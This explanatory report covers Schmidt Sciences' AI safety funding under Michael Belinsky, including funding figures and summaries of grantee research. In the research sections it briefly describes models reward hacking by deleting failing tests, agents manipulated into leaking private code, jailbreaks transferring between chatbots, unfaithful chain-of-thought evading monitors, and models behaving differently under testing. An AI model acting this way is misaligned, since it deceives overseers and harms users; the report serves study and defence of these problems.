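# Michael Belinsky and Schmidt Sciences' funding of AI safety science

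## Michael Belinsky and the case that AI safety science is underfunded

In February 2025, the American charity Schmidt Sciences introduced the grantmaker Michael (Mike) Belinsky as the lead of its new AI Safety Science programme. The programme, later renamed the Science of Trustworthy AI, funds technical research into AI safety. At the launch, Belinsky said that philanthropy, AI companies and government all spend too little on this research, and funders have since spent enough to test his claim.

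### Schmidt Sciences and technical AI safety

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024 to bring their science philanthropy together. According to Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs*, it is a non-profit company and a subsidiary of the couple's Fund for Strategic Innovation. It has five centres: AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and science systems. Its staff look for researchers with early and risky hypotheses. They do not accept unsolicited proposals, so scientists must wait for a request for proposals (RFP), a public call describing the research the funder wants. Grants do not normally cover indirect costs, the overheads that a university adds to a research budget for buildings and administration. When Schmidt Sciences makes an exception, it usually allows at most 10%.

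Safety is a small part of Schmidt Sciences' work on AI. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the grant platform Manifund for people seeking or giving money in the field, counts eleven staff under AI and advanced computing and guesses that about two of them work on safety. It describes the wider AI portfolio as focused more on beneficial uses of AI and speeding up its capabilities.

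Technical AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to find out in advance whether they will. It belongs mostly to computer science and is separate from legal and policy work on AI, though the two often share funders. Developers build a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, by training it on enormous amounts of text and then adjusting its behaviour with more training. Safety research is needed because nobody writes down most of the model's rules, so nobody can check them by reading them. Researchers instead write tests, study the model's internal workings, or design ways for people and other programs to supervise it. Much of this work is called alignment research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a notice from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes it as seeking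 ways to make AI do what people mean it to do without causing damage or escaping their supervision. The notice warns that methods which work on today's models may not work on more capable ones.

### From impact bonds to AI

Belinsky came to AI safety funding from development finance. A native of St Petersburg, Russia, he studied economics and government at Dartmouth College and earned a master's in public policy at Harvard Kennedy School, where he was managing editor of the *Harvard Kennedy Review*, according to the staff directory The Org. *Michael Belinsky*, a later entry in The Org, also lists early jobs in economic consulting and in support of "pay-for-success" contracts for the Commonwealth of Massachusetts.

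He then co-founded Instiglio, a social enterprise that designs impact bonds and other results-based finance for low- and middle-income countries. There he led the team that designed India's first impact bond, the Educate Girls Development Impact Bond. His Schmidt Sciences staff profile, *Mike Belinsky*, credits the bond with improving primary education outcomes and calls it a model for later ones in India and elsewhere. He received an Echoing Green fellowship and a Forbes 30 Under 30 award for social entrepreneurs for this work.

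An impact bond is a contract that ties an investor's repayment to a project's results. The investor pays a charity up front to run the project, for instance to get girls into school and teach them to read. The parties agree beforehand what they will measure and what each unit of improvement is worth. At the end, an independent evaluator takes the measurements, and an outcome payer repays the investor according to the score, with a return if the project did well. If it did badly, the investor loses some or all of the money. The outcome payer is usually a foundation or an aid agency in a development impact bond, and is a government in the domestic version. None of Belinsky's biographies connects this experience with the AI programme, which makes research grants.

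After Instiglio, Belinsky worked as a principal at The Bridgespan Group, which advises foundations and non-profits. He helped build its impact investing practice. He then became Director of Talent Ventures at Schmidt Futures, another of the Schmidts' philanthropic ventures, before moving to Schmidt Sciences.

His title at Schmidt Sciences varies slightly by source. The charity's profile lists him as "a Director in the AI Institute", supporting its strategy, management and programme design. SCAI's *Michael BELINSKY* (2025), a profile for the Singapore Conference on AI that April, repeats that text under the heading "Director, AI Institute", and The Org lists him as "Director & Institute Lead". He may no longer hold the post. According to Manifund's bulletin, as updated on 1 November 2026, he left in July 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in the AI company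 OpenAI, and Schmidt Sciences had named no successor. The report is specific enough to take seriously, but no second source confirms it. Schmidt Sciences' undated profile still lists him as a director, and he is not among the three people the bulletin lists as publicly named staff of the foundation's AI resilience team.

### The claim and the reasons behind it

Belinsky made the claim in Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), the press release that announced the programme's first grants. He called the science of AI safety new, crucial and "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government". In a second sentence, he said he was proud to support the researchers. These two sentences are his only known public comments on AI.

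Belinsky did not say how much money would be enough, and "underfunded" can mean several things. The field may have too little money relative to the danger, to what companies spend on making models more powerful, or to the number of good projects waiting for a grant. Figures that support one of these claims may count against another.

The reasons appear only in material that Schmidt Sciences published without a named author. In its press release, Schmidt Sciences mentions limited safety benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing models), funding far below what future risks require, and university researchers without the resources to contribute. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, the programme's page under its new name, covers each in more detail.

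Schmidt Sciences argues that evaluations fail where people most need them. A model may score well and then behave differently in conditions unlike those of its training or testing (distribution shift), in long interactions, or once it can use tools. Many tests are brittle or overlap heavily. Some are easy to "train to", so a good score shows little more than that the developer prepared for the test. The charity wants tests with construct validity, which measure the property they claim to measure, and predictive validity, whose results predict behaviour in real use. An honesty test made up of trivia questions would lack construct validity, because a model could pass it by knowing a great deal. A better honesty test would still lack predictive validity if a model passed it and then misreported its own work on a long programming job. These problems are good reason to think the research is unfinished,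 but weaker reason to think it lacks money.

Leading AI labs do most of the safety research on the largest models. Ambitious research of this kind takes time, substantial computing power, and several kinds of expertise. Money alone does not give academics access to commercial models, which is presumably why the first cohort's grants came with computing support from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models through its API.

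Both rest on an argument from economics. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A published method for detecting deception in a model fits this description. Suppose it costs $5 million to develop and is worth $1 million to each of ten AI companies. Together the companies would gain $10 million from $5 million of spending, but a company that paid for the work alone would lose $4 million, so each does better to wait for someone else to publish. By contrast, a company that improves its own product keeps most of the revenue from the improvement. Schmidt Sciences puts the point cautiously, saying that commercial incentives are "often weaker" for foundational, pre-product safety science than for capabilities and products, especially when the benefits are diffuse or far off. It therefore calls on philanthropists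 to support academics and non-profits.

That argument is respectable, but it supports a narrower claim than Belinsky's. Much safety work pays for itself, because a chatbot that no longer leaks customers' data is a better product. One would therefore expect labs to spend freely on the safety of their own products and sparingly on general methods, which is a problem with the mix of research more than with its total. Companies can also pool their money, as some have done. Governments usually supply public goods, so the case for a charity also depends on governments falling short.

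### What other funders paid

Eight months after the launch, the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, made a much fuller case in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Only part of Coefficient Giving's argument concerns the total amount of funding. It also points out that Good Ventures passes over some promising grants, including some to conservative policy groups, and that policy organisations need a mixture of backers because the source of their money affects who will listen to them. It adds that a dominant funder makes mistakes that nobody else corrects. As an example, it says it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more productive.

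Coefficient Giving argues that total funding is too low by comparing it with climate philanthropy. Philanthropists gave roughly $9–15 billion to climate mitigation in 2023, which Coefficient Giving puts at about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies something like $450–750 million for AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving also says it can typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal spending on AI safety. Both comparisons come from an organisation that advises donors and wants more of them, and the second partly reflects what Good Ventures will not fund. The argument about blind spots seems stronger, and it fits Schmidt Sciences well, because a $10 million programme hardly changes the total but does add another group of people deciding what is worth funding.

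Schmidt Sciences also contributes to funds that others run. The largest with a published total is the Alignment Project, led by UK AISI. In July 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced that it would join a coalition planning to direct up to $20 million to alignment research, with grants of up to $1.3 million per project plus computing resources (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). UK AISI put the fund at over £15 million at launch. By early 2026, new partners had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and had chosen its first 60 grantees by early 2026. UK AISI reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million but does not say how much Schmidt Sciences gave.

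The AI Safety Fund is older and smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set it up in late 2023 with philanthropic partners including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. These four rivals are jointly funding research that, by the public-good argument, none would fund alone, though the sum is tiny for companies of their size. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at over $10 million and reports a round of 11 grants, chosen from over 100 proposals and worth more than $5 million in total. It does not list each contributor's share. The remaining money is for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks.

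FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, shows how misleading a list of funders can be. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and two others as principal supporters for 2025, but did not say how much each gave. Longterm Wiki (2026) reproduces a grant record of $28.675 million over three years from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) alone. If the copy is accurate and the total was not far above $30 million, the other four gave one or two million dollars in total. Some of Schmidt Sciences' money may also appear twice in the list, because Schmidt Sciences helped to pay for the AI Safety Fund.

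### The claim against later figures

Manifund's bulletin has the most complete list of philanthropic funding. Many of its numbers are best guesses from public information, and it counts some dollars twice where one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
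| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Five smaller funders together | about $7m | about $78m |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total overstates funding for AI safety because Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and some of the rest is only planned. Schmidt Sciences' $20 million is also an estimate; by 1 November it had announced no awards from its 2026 calls. Even with these caveats, funding appears to have grown substantially. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is the source for a figure in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing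 AI risk in 2020. Comparing the 2026 total with the 2023 climate figures would lower Coefficient Giving's ratio of 20 to between five and eight.

The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that the rising prominence of AI had not yet brought in many new ones. Coefficient Giving alone provided more than two thirds of the 2025 total.

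The evidence is much weaker for the companies and governments in Belinsky's sentence. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, estimates that in 2025 AI labs spent $400–700 million on safety internally, governments $100–200 million, universities $50–100 million and philanthropists $150–250 million, for a world total of $700 million to $1.25 billion. The philanthropic figure must be too low if Manifund's $566 million is anywhere near right. Using Manifund's figure instead gives a total of roughly $1.1–1.6 billion, which probably counts some university grants twice. None of these sources gives a total for 2026 that includes the labs' own spending.

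The labs' line also depends on what counts as safety. The wiki includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model and makes chatbots more useful as well as safer. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing and concluded that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that investment in their roles looked like a rounding error next to spending on more powerful systems. By that measure, Belinsky's criticism of the labs still looked fair a year after he made it.

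The sources contradict each other on whether governments or philanthropists spend more on AI safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study of how the field's research directions arose, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national bodies began to fund research. The wiki puts government spending below philanthropic spending in 2025, and far below with Manifund's figures. The study's count of grants may be incomplete, since it includes only about $1 million for interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Besides the Alignment Project, Manifund lists another government programme, AI Forge, which is run jointly by two American agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and offers university-led teams about $1.5 million for a year.

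The evidence is mixed on whether good projects still go without money. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applications, though reviewers had endorsed 91. This is direct evidence, on a small scale, that work experts liked went unfunded. The Alignment Project's 60 awards from over 800 applications are weaker evidence of the same problem, since the rejected proposals may simply have been poor. On the other side, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes staff encouraging grantees to come back with bigger plans, which a funder would not do if worthy requests far exceeded its budget.

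The broad claim that philanthropy underfunds AI safety was therefore easier to defend in February 2025 than it is now. A narrower claim, that open and foundational research at universities is short of money, fits the programme's reasoning better and may well still be true. The funding totals cannot be used to test it, because they combine such research with policy work, training courses and security. For example, Coefficient Giving's figure of $351 million for its 2025 commitments to technical safety includes security and fieldbuilding.

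Much larger sums may follow. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Bradley Olson expected the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations (2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Anthropic has since gone public. The company had pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders had pledged 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. It is unknown how much of this money will reach safety research.

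Money from this source also weakens the distinction Belinsky drew between philanthropy and the labs. A gift from an Anthropic founder is philanthropy, but its size depends on Anthropic's share price, and it may pay for research into Anthropic's models. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how safety funders would fare if the leading labs lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. Schmidt Sciences may not be an exception, since Eric Schmidt made his fortune at Google, a leading AI developer.

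## The first 27 projects, announced in February 2025

Schmidt Sciences announced its first AI safety grants on 11 February 2025, dividing $10 million among 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. It later put the total at "more than $10 million", so the average may be a little higher. A grant of that size might employ two or three junior researchers for a couple of years, but it would not train a large model. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, quotes a newspaper essay in which Eric Schmidt put the cost of developing many LLMs at over $100 million each, so the whole programme would pay for at most a tenth of one.

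The Center for AI Safety and OpenAI therefore contributed help in kind, in the form of computing and API access. Computing lets researchers train models themselves or examine the inner workings of existing ones. An API lets a researcher's own program send text to a commercial model and receive its answers, but gives no access to the model's training data or internal workings. Schmidt Sciences also planned to bring the grantees together in California later that year to show their work to each other and to interested organisations.

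Eric Schmidt's public reason for the programme was the risk that AI systems will act "in ways that contradict human values and interests", which he considered avoidable. Stu Feldman, the charity's chief scientist and president, described the programme as "a movement to energize the scientific community into action". Many modest grants suit Feldman's aim because each one gives another research group a reason to work on safety, but they are less suited to solving a single hard problem, since no group gets enough money to attack it at scale.

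### The cohort

Schmidt Sciences said little in its announcement about how it chose the 27 projects, and did not name the reviewers or give the number of applicants. It usually approaches researchers itself, which suggests that it invited these ones, but it also promised "additional calls for proposals", which suggests that there had already been one.

Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reproduces a 2026 version of the programme page. That version names 25 researchers or teams, in the same order as the first 25 titles on Schmidt Sciences' current page. Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford lead three projects each. Institutions in Canada, Switzerland, Germany and Britain lead six, and two non-profits, FAR.AI and Atlas Computing, lead one each. Schmidt Sciences calls academics "underleveraged" in this research, but few of these researchers are little known and in poor departments.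 Yoshua Bengio, for example, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The charity's point about scarce resources therefore has to hold even for prominent researchers, which is plausible.

The charity does not sort the projects by subject. The grouping below is this report's own, based only on the titles, and several projects would fit in two groups.

| Group | Projects | Example |
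|---|---|---|
| Agents and multi-agent systems | 11 | *Multi-Agent AI Safety via Dynamic Games* |
| Evaluation and benchmarks | 7 | *What Counts as Contamination?* |
| Attacks and defences | 3 | *Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses* |
| Guardrails and formal or statistical guarantees | 3 | *A Conformal Safety Assurance Framework for Large Language Models* |
| Training and internal workings | 3 | *Tracing and Eliminating Harmful Capabilities Across Model Generations* |

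Twelve of the 27 titles mention agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, as well as producing text. Many of those projects also build tests. "Contamination" means that a model's training data included the test questions, which inflates its score. Only one title mentions morality, although Schmidt's reason for the programme was about human values. Most of the projects study whether anyone can measure what these systems do.

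### Checking one AI system with another

Bengio, of the Mila institute in Montreal, proposed an "LLM-Derived Guardrail for Frontier Models as a Step Towards a Cautious Scientist AI". A guardrail is a separate check on what an AI system does. According to his grantee page, Schmidt Sciences' *Yoshua Bengio*, the project aims to develop quantitative guardrails that reduce risks, whereas much existing work only detects dangerous capabilities. Such a guardrail would typically estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director*, a notice from the British research funder ARIA, describes the wider Cautious Scientist agenda as a search for efficient ways to give high assurance that an AI system will not act harmfully.

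A trustworthy estimate is hard to get. A related Bengio project, which the Canadian research organisation CIFAR funds, gives some idea of his method. It uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce many candidate explanations, each roughly in proportion to its score. Suppose an action is harmless under the most likely explanation of a user's request, which has a probability of 70%, but dangerous under several others, which have a combined probability of 30%. A system that sampled many explanations would detect the danger, whereas one that considered only the most likely would allow the action.

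In The Star's *AI pioneer launches research group to help build safer agents* (2025), Bengio says that today's agents often come with a monitor, but that developers design it much like the system it watches, which can make it an inadequate check. The project's title is open to the same objection, since a guardrail derived from an LLM could have this fault. His answer seems to be to train the guardrail to explain what people say instead of imitating it. He has since taken the idea to LawZero, a non-profit incubated at Mila that builds AI without goals of its own, partly to oversee agents. UK AISI lists LawZero's "Scientist AI" among the first 60 awards of the Alignment Project, which Schmidt Sciences also supports. Bengio advises the Alignment Project, though expert reviewers and a moderation board assess its proposals.

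Zico Kolter's project at Carnegie Mellon studies how far two AI systems share weaknesses. Adversarial transfer occurs when an attack developed against one model also works on others. An attacker can then develop an attack on a freely available model and use it against a commercial one. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* mentions 2023 research that got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, three chatbots from different companies.

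Nobody knows quite why attacks transfer between models. The models may have similar training text or designs, or some attacks may exploit a feature that any competent language model must have. Commercial models differ in training text and design at the same time, so comparing them cannot separate the causes. Kolter therefore planned to train a collection of LLMs that vary in ways relevant to transfer and measure how well attacks on one work on the others, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Zico Kolter*. This is a good use of the programme's computing, since API access would help little. If shared training text is the cause, a guardrail model trained on different text may hold when the main model fails, but it will help much less if every competent model has the same weakness.

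### Five nines

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton took up the mistakes that agents make even when no one is attacking them. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Arvind Narayanan*, his project would design verifiers that check the accuracy of AI systems and so make agents more reliable. Engineers use "five nines" for 99.999% reliability, which for a telephone network means about five minutes of failure a year. The charity does not specify whether the 99.999% applies to each step or to a whole task, which makes a large difference.

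If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake spoils the task, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For a task of 1,000 steps:

- at 99% per step, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts;
- at 99.9% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time;
- at 99.999% per step, it succeeds 99% of the time.

So even an agent that gets 99.999% of steps right fails about one 1,000-step task in a hundred. This calculation is too pessimistic where an agent can notice and repair its errors, which a verifier can help it do. If a verifier catches 99 of every 100 mistakes made by the agent with 99.9% reliability, in time for the agent to correct them, only one step in 100,000 goes wrong, and success over 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 99%. But if the verifier has the same weaknesses as the agent and misses half the mistakes, success reaches only 61%. Reliability therefore depends,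 as Bengio's guardrail does, on a checker that fails in different places from the system it checks.

Narayanan's group has since measured reliability directly, although there is no evidence linking that study to the grant. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* summarises the study, in which the group tested 14 frontier models using twelve reliability metrics and more than 500 benchmark runs. The agents behaved differently from one run to the next, failed when the researchers changed the input slightly, and could not tell when they were likely to fail.

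### What the tests found

Maarten Sap and Graham Neubig's project at Carnegie Mellon has the clearest published result. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the AI Safety Science programme and DARPA, the American defence research agency. The team gave agents a working computer with a browser, files, a command line and a messaging tool, isolated so that nothing could do harm outside it. Simulated characters, such as colleagues and customers, could write to the agent and try to mislead it. The team wrote 80 tasks by hand, had OpenAI's GPT-4o produce variations, and checked all 356 resulting tasks themselves. The tasks cover eight kinds of risk, from privacy breaches to financial loss. In one, a dismissed employee asks the agent to make a company's private code public, and several models did so.

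The team graded each run in two ways. A script checked the computer afterwards for specific damage, such as a deleted file. A second model, GPT-4.1, read the agent's reasoning and actions and also counted unsafe attempts that failed. By GPT-4.1's grading, the seven models' rates of unsafe behavior ranged from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini, among runs that reached a point of danger.

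The scripts' results put the models in almost the opposite order from the headline figures: o3-mini did damage in 32% of such runs, the lowest rate of the seven, and GPT-5 in 52%, the highest. One likely reason is that more capable agents complete more of their tasks, including the harmful parts. The judge, GPT-4.1, was also lenient. When two people graded 100 of GPT-4o's runs, they rated 72% unsafe, while GPT-4.1 rated 36% unsafe. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. The study is good evidence that agents of 2025 were often unsafe, but it does not reliably show which was safest.

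Daniel Kang's project at Illinois measures how well agents can carry out cyberattacks. For *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 40 web applications with publicly known critical flaws, isolated each from the internet, and had agents running on GPT-4o try to break into them. With five attempts per flaw, the best agents exploited 13% of the flaws without a description and 25% when given the public description. Preparing each flaw took 5 to 24 hours of skilled work, or 200 to 960 hours for all 40. Running the agents cost less than $100, so this kind of research needs money mainly to pay people.

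The paper thanks "the Schmidt Sciences Foundation" and Open Philanthropy, but it came out only a month after the grants, so much of the work was probably under way before they were awarded. The funding is even harder to trace for *SoSBench* (2025), a test of model safety in six scientific fields, which thanks "Schmidt Science" without naming a programme.

AI agents soon did well on CVE-Bench, with OpenAI reporting a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on cybersecurity agents. The set-up differed from earlier tests, and the score comes from the first version of CVE-Bench, which had flaws that Kang helped to find. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist for tests of agents and applies it to ten popular ones. Seven could mark a failed task as a success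 or the reverse, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill or could not pass even with it. On a customer-service test called τ-bench, an agent that returned nothing scored 38%, ahead of one running on GPT-4o, because some requests were impossible and the test counted an empty response as a correct refusal. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench reduced the overstatement of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Schmidt Sciences' complaint about weak safety tests evidently applies to its own grantees' work too, as Kang, to his credit, helped to show.

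Bo Li's project, also at Illinois, would build a virtual environment in which algorithms automatically probe AI systems for faults. According to Adams, Li wants to know what level of access to a model each kind of evaluation requires. Some faults show in a model's answers, but others may be visible only to someone who can inspect its internal workings, which an API does not allow.

### Independence from AI companies

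Li's question is awkward for the programme because OpenAI decides what its API shows. Schmidt Sciences wanted to strengthen researchers outside the labs, yet it had a lab supply their access to models. Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee, a post he still held in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He co-founded Gray Swan AI, a security company with a commercial interest in attacks on models. Karthik Narasimhan, another grantee, spent a year at OpenAI and contributed to its GPT model, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Karthik Narasimhan*. Granted AI's copy of the programme page lists a member of OpenAI's technical staff on the advisory board, but it does not show whether the board existed in 2025 or helped to choose the grantees.

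There is no sign that any of this softened a result. An OpenAI model came last in *OpenAgentSafety* under both grading methods, and the lenient judge was also OpenAI's. Kolter's project trains its own models to study a weakness shared by different companies' models, so he is not evaluating his own company's work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that Kolter seemed "a good choice" to run the safety committee. A funder trying to please AI companies would probably not have picked Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book attacking exaggerated claims about AI.

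The more serious worry is that scientists with free API access will tend to study what an API can reveal. A company can also retire a model or withdraw access halfway through a project. Schmidt Sciences did not say in its announcement what the access was worth or what conditions OpenAI attached. It would matter, for example, if OpenAI could see results before publication.

The arrangement also looks avoidable. Anyone can buy API access, and at CVE-Bench's prices a $370,000 grant would cover a great deal of it. Some projects use far more, but for many the gift saved little money, and it made the programme look somewhat less independent. Kolter's case is harder, because few people understand these attacks as well as he does, and excluding everyone with a company tie would rule out much of the field's expertise. Disclosing such ties, as on his grantee page, seems sensible.

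The programme is more separate from AI developers than their own AI Safety Fund, whose grants, as listed by the Frontier Model Forum, include another Illinois study of the cybersecurity risks of agents. Schmidt Sciences funded its first cohort, while OpenAI provided access. The separation has since become less clear. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) bars companies from leading projects but allows them to join as partners. Google DeepMind and Google.org also co-fund the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* with Schmidt Sciences.

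## The 2025 call on the safety of inference-time compute

Schmidt Sciences opened a second round of AI safety funding on 13 March 2025, a month after it announced the first. The first round's 27 projects ranged across the field, but the new request for proposals focused on a recent development, models that do much of their computing while they answer. Ryan Gajarawala, the contact for applicants, called this way of building models "poorly understood" in a notice on the forum LessWrong, *Schmidt Sciences Technical AI Safety RFP on Inference-Time Compute* (2025). The call includes no statement from Belinsky.

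### Why reasoning models raised new questions

Developers had improved LLMs mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text, but by early 2025 they had found that a model also does better if it works through a problem before answering. The computation it uses to do this is called inference-time compute. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought, checks some of them, drops approaches that fail, and then answers. Early examples were OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and so makes it more likely to repeat what led to them. In the simplest version, the reward depends on the final answer and not on whether the steps are honest.

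The written steps might help a supervisor. A programming model may write that it plans to delete a failing test instead of fixing the fault, and a second program that reads the steps can raise an alarm before it does. This works best if the steps are faithful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithfulness as whether the model's explanation accurately reflects the process behind its answer. It warns that unfaithful steps could lead people in law, medicine or finance to overestimate how well they understand a model.

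Reinforcement learning also encourages reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as by deleting a test that its code fails. Extra thinking can also make an older safety test misleading. Suppose a model gets around a safeguard in 1% of attempts. A test that allows one attempt will usually find nothing wrong, but if the model can make 100 independent attempts while it thinks, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure would usually be lower, but a test result at one level of computing may be a poor guide to the result at another.

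### The question and the terms

Applicants had to name the most critical technical safety challenge or opportunity that inference-time compute had created, and explain how they would address it. Including opportunities meant that applicants could also propose using the extra compute to make models safer. Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) gave chain-of-thought faithfulness and safer ways of prompting models as examples, but did not limit applicants to them.

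Researchers had until 30 April to submit an expression of interest of up to 500 words, and could discuss their ideas with staff in online office hours. In May, Schmidt Sciences would invite some of them to write full proposals. It listed five criteria:

- fit with the call and its focus on inference-time compute;
- fit with the basic research part of the programme's agenda;
- the likelihood of a real advance in AI safety;
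- novelty;
- the applicant's track record.

The winners would receive up to $500,000 each for 12 to 18 months, plus computing and API credits like those the first cohort received. Schmidt Sciences wanted teams that could start in the third quarter of 2025, and particularly encouraged collaborations beyond North America and Western Europe.

Schmidt Sciences applies its usual 10% cap on indirect costs to the total award, so a $500,000 grant can include $50,000 for them, leaving $450,000 for salaries, computing and other direct costs. American federal agencies pay much more, using a rate that each university negotiates with the government, but they apply it only to some direct costs. The rate doesn't cover equipment, tuition or anything above the first $50,000 passed to each partner institution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally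 Funded Research* (2026). It averages 58%, according to an economics study cited in the Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026).

For a project with $450,000 of direct costs, of which $120,000 falls outside the federal base, a federal agency paying 58% would add about $191,000 in overheads, for a total of $641,000. Overheads would be 30% of the grant, compared with 10% under the Schmidt Sciences cap, and the university would receive $141,000 more for the same research. That 30% share is slightly on the high side of normal. Attain Partners' *Indirect Cost Rates and Recovery* (2026), a study for two American university associations, puts federal overheads at 25% to 30% of a project's total budget on average.

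Many private foundations also set a low cap, paying 15% or less for indirect costs. University associations object to comparing foundation rates with federal ones, because foundations and federal agencies classify direct and indirect costs differently. Still, a rich university can absorb a shortfall more easily than a poor one, so the cap fits poorly with the programme's aim of bringing more academics into the field.

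Schmidt Sciences excluded policy and governance work, guidelines for organisations, and studies that rely on people to evaluate or attack models, though research on a person and a model working together could qualify. It also excluded alignment theory, catastrophic-risk research, work on training, and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) unless they concerned inference-time compute. That boundary was hard to draw because developers create reasoning models through training. The title of one project on the eventual list, *Enhancing Alignment through Interaction and Rich Forms of Feedback*, mentions neither reasoning nor inference.

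Researchers can write a 500-word proposal in a day or two, which makes it easier to try an unusual idea. Because the call covers one question, several groups can work on the same problem and check one another's results. But reviewers who see only 500 words may rely heavily on applicants' reputations. The timetable also suits tests of existing models better than slow theoretical work. Every model named in the call had a successor before the first projects were due to finish, in the third quarter of 2026, so the projects' findings will matter mainly if they also hold for later models.

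### The 20 projects

By 2026, Schmidt Sciences listed 20 projects under inference-time compute. They would have cost $10 million if each had received the maximum, but at least one received less. The list gives titles without investigators or amounts, so the grouping below is approximate.

| Group | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and readable reasoning | 6 | *Will Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Significantly Improve Safety?* |
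| Steering models towards safer answers | 5 | *Reasoning with Foresight: Safe Inference via Q-Value Guided Decoding* |
| Reward hacking and goal-directed agents | 2 | *Preventing Reward Hacking at Inference-Time with Reinforcement Learning* |
| Behaviour under testing | 2 | *Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models* |
| Unlearning | 1 | *Toward Safe Reasoning: Test-Time Unlearning of Sensitive Knowledge Beyond Final Answers* |
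| Other risks and limits | 4 | *Fundamental Limitations of the Test Time Compute Paradigm* |

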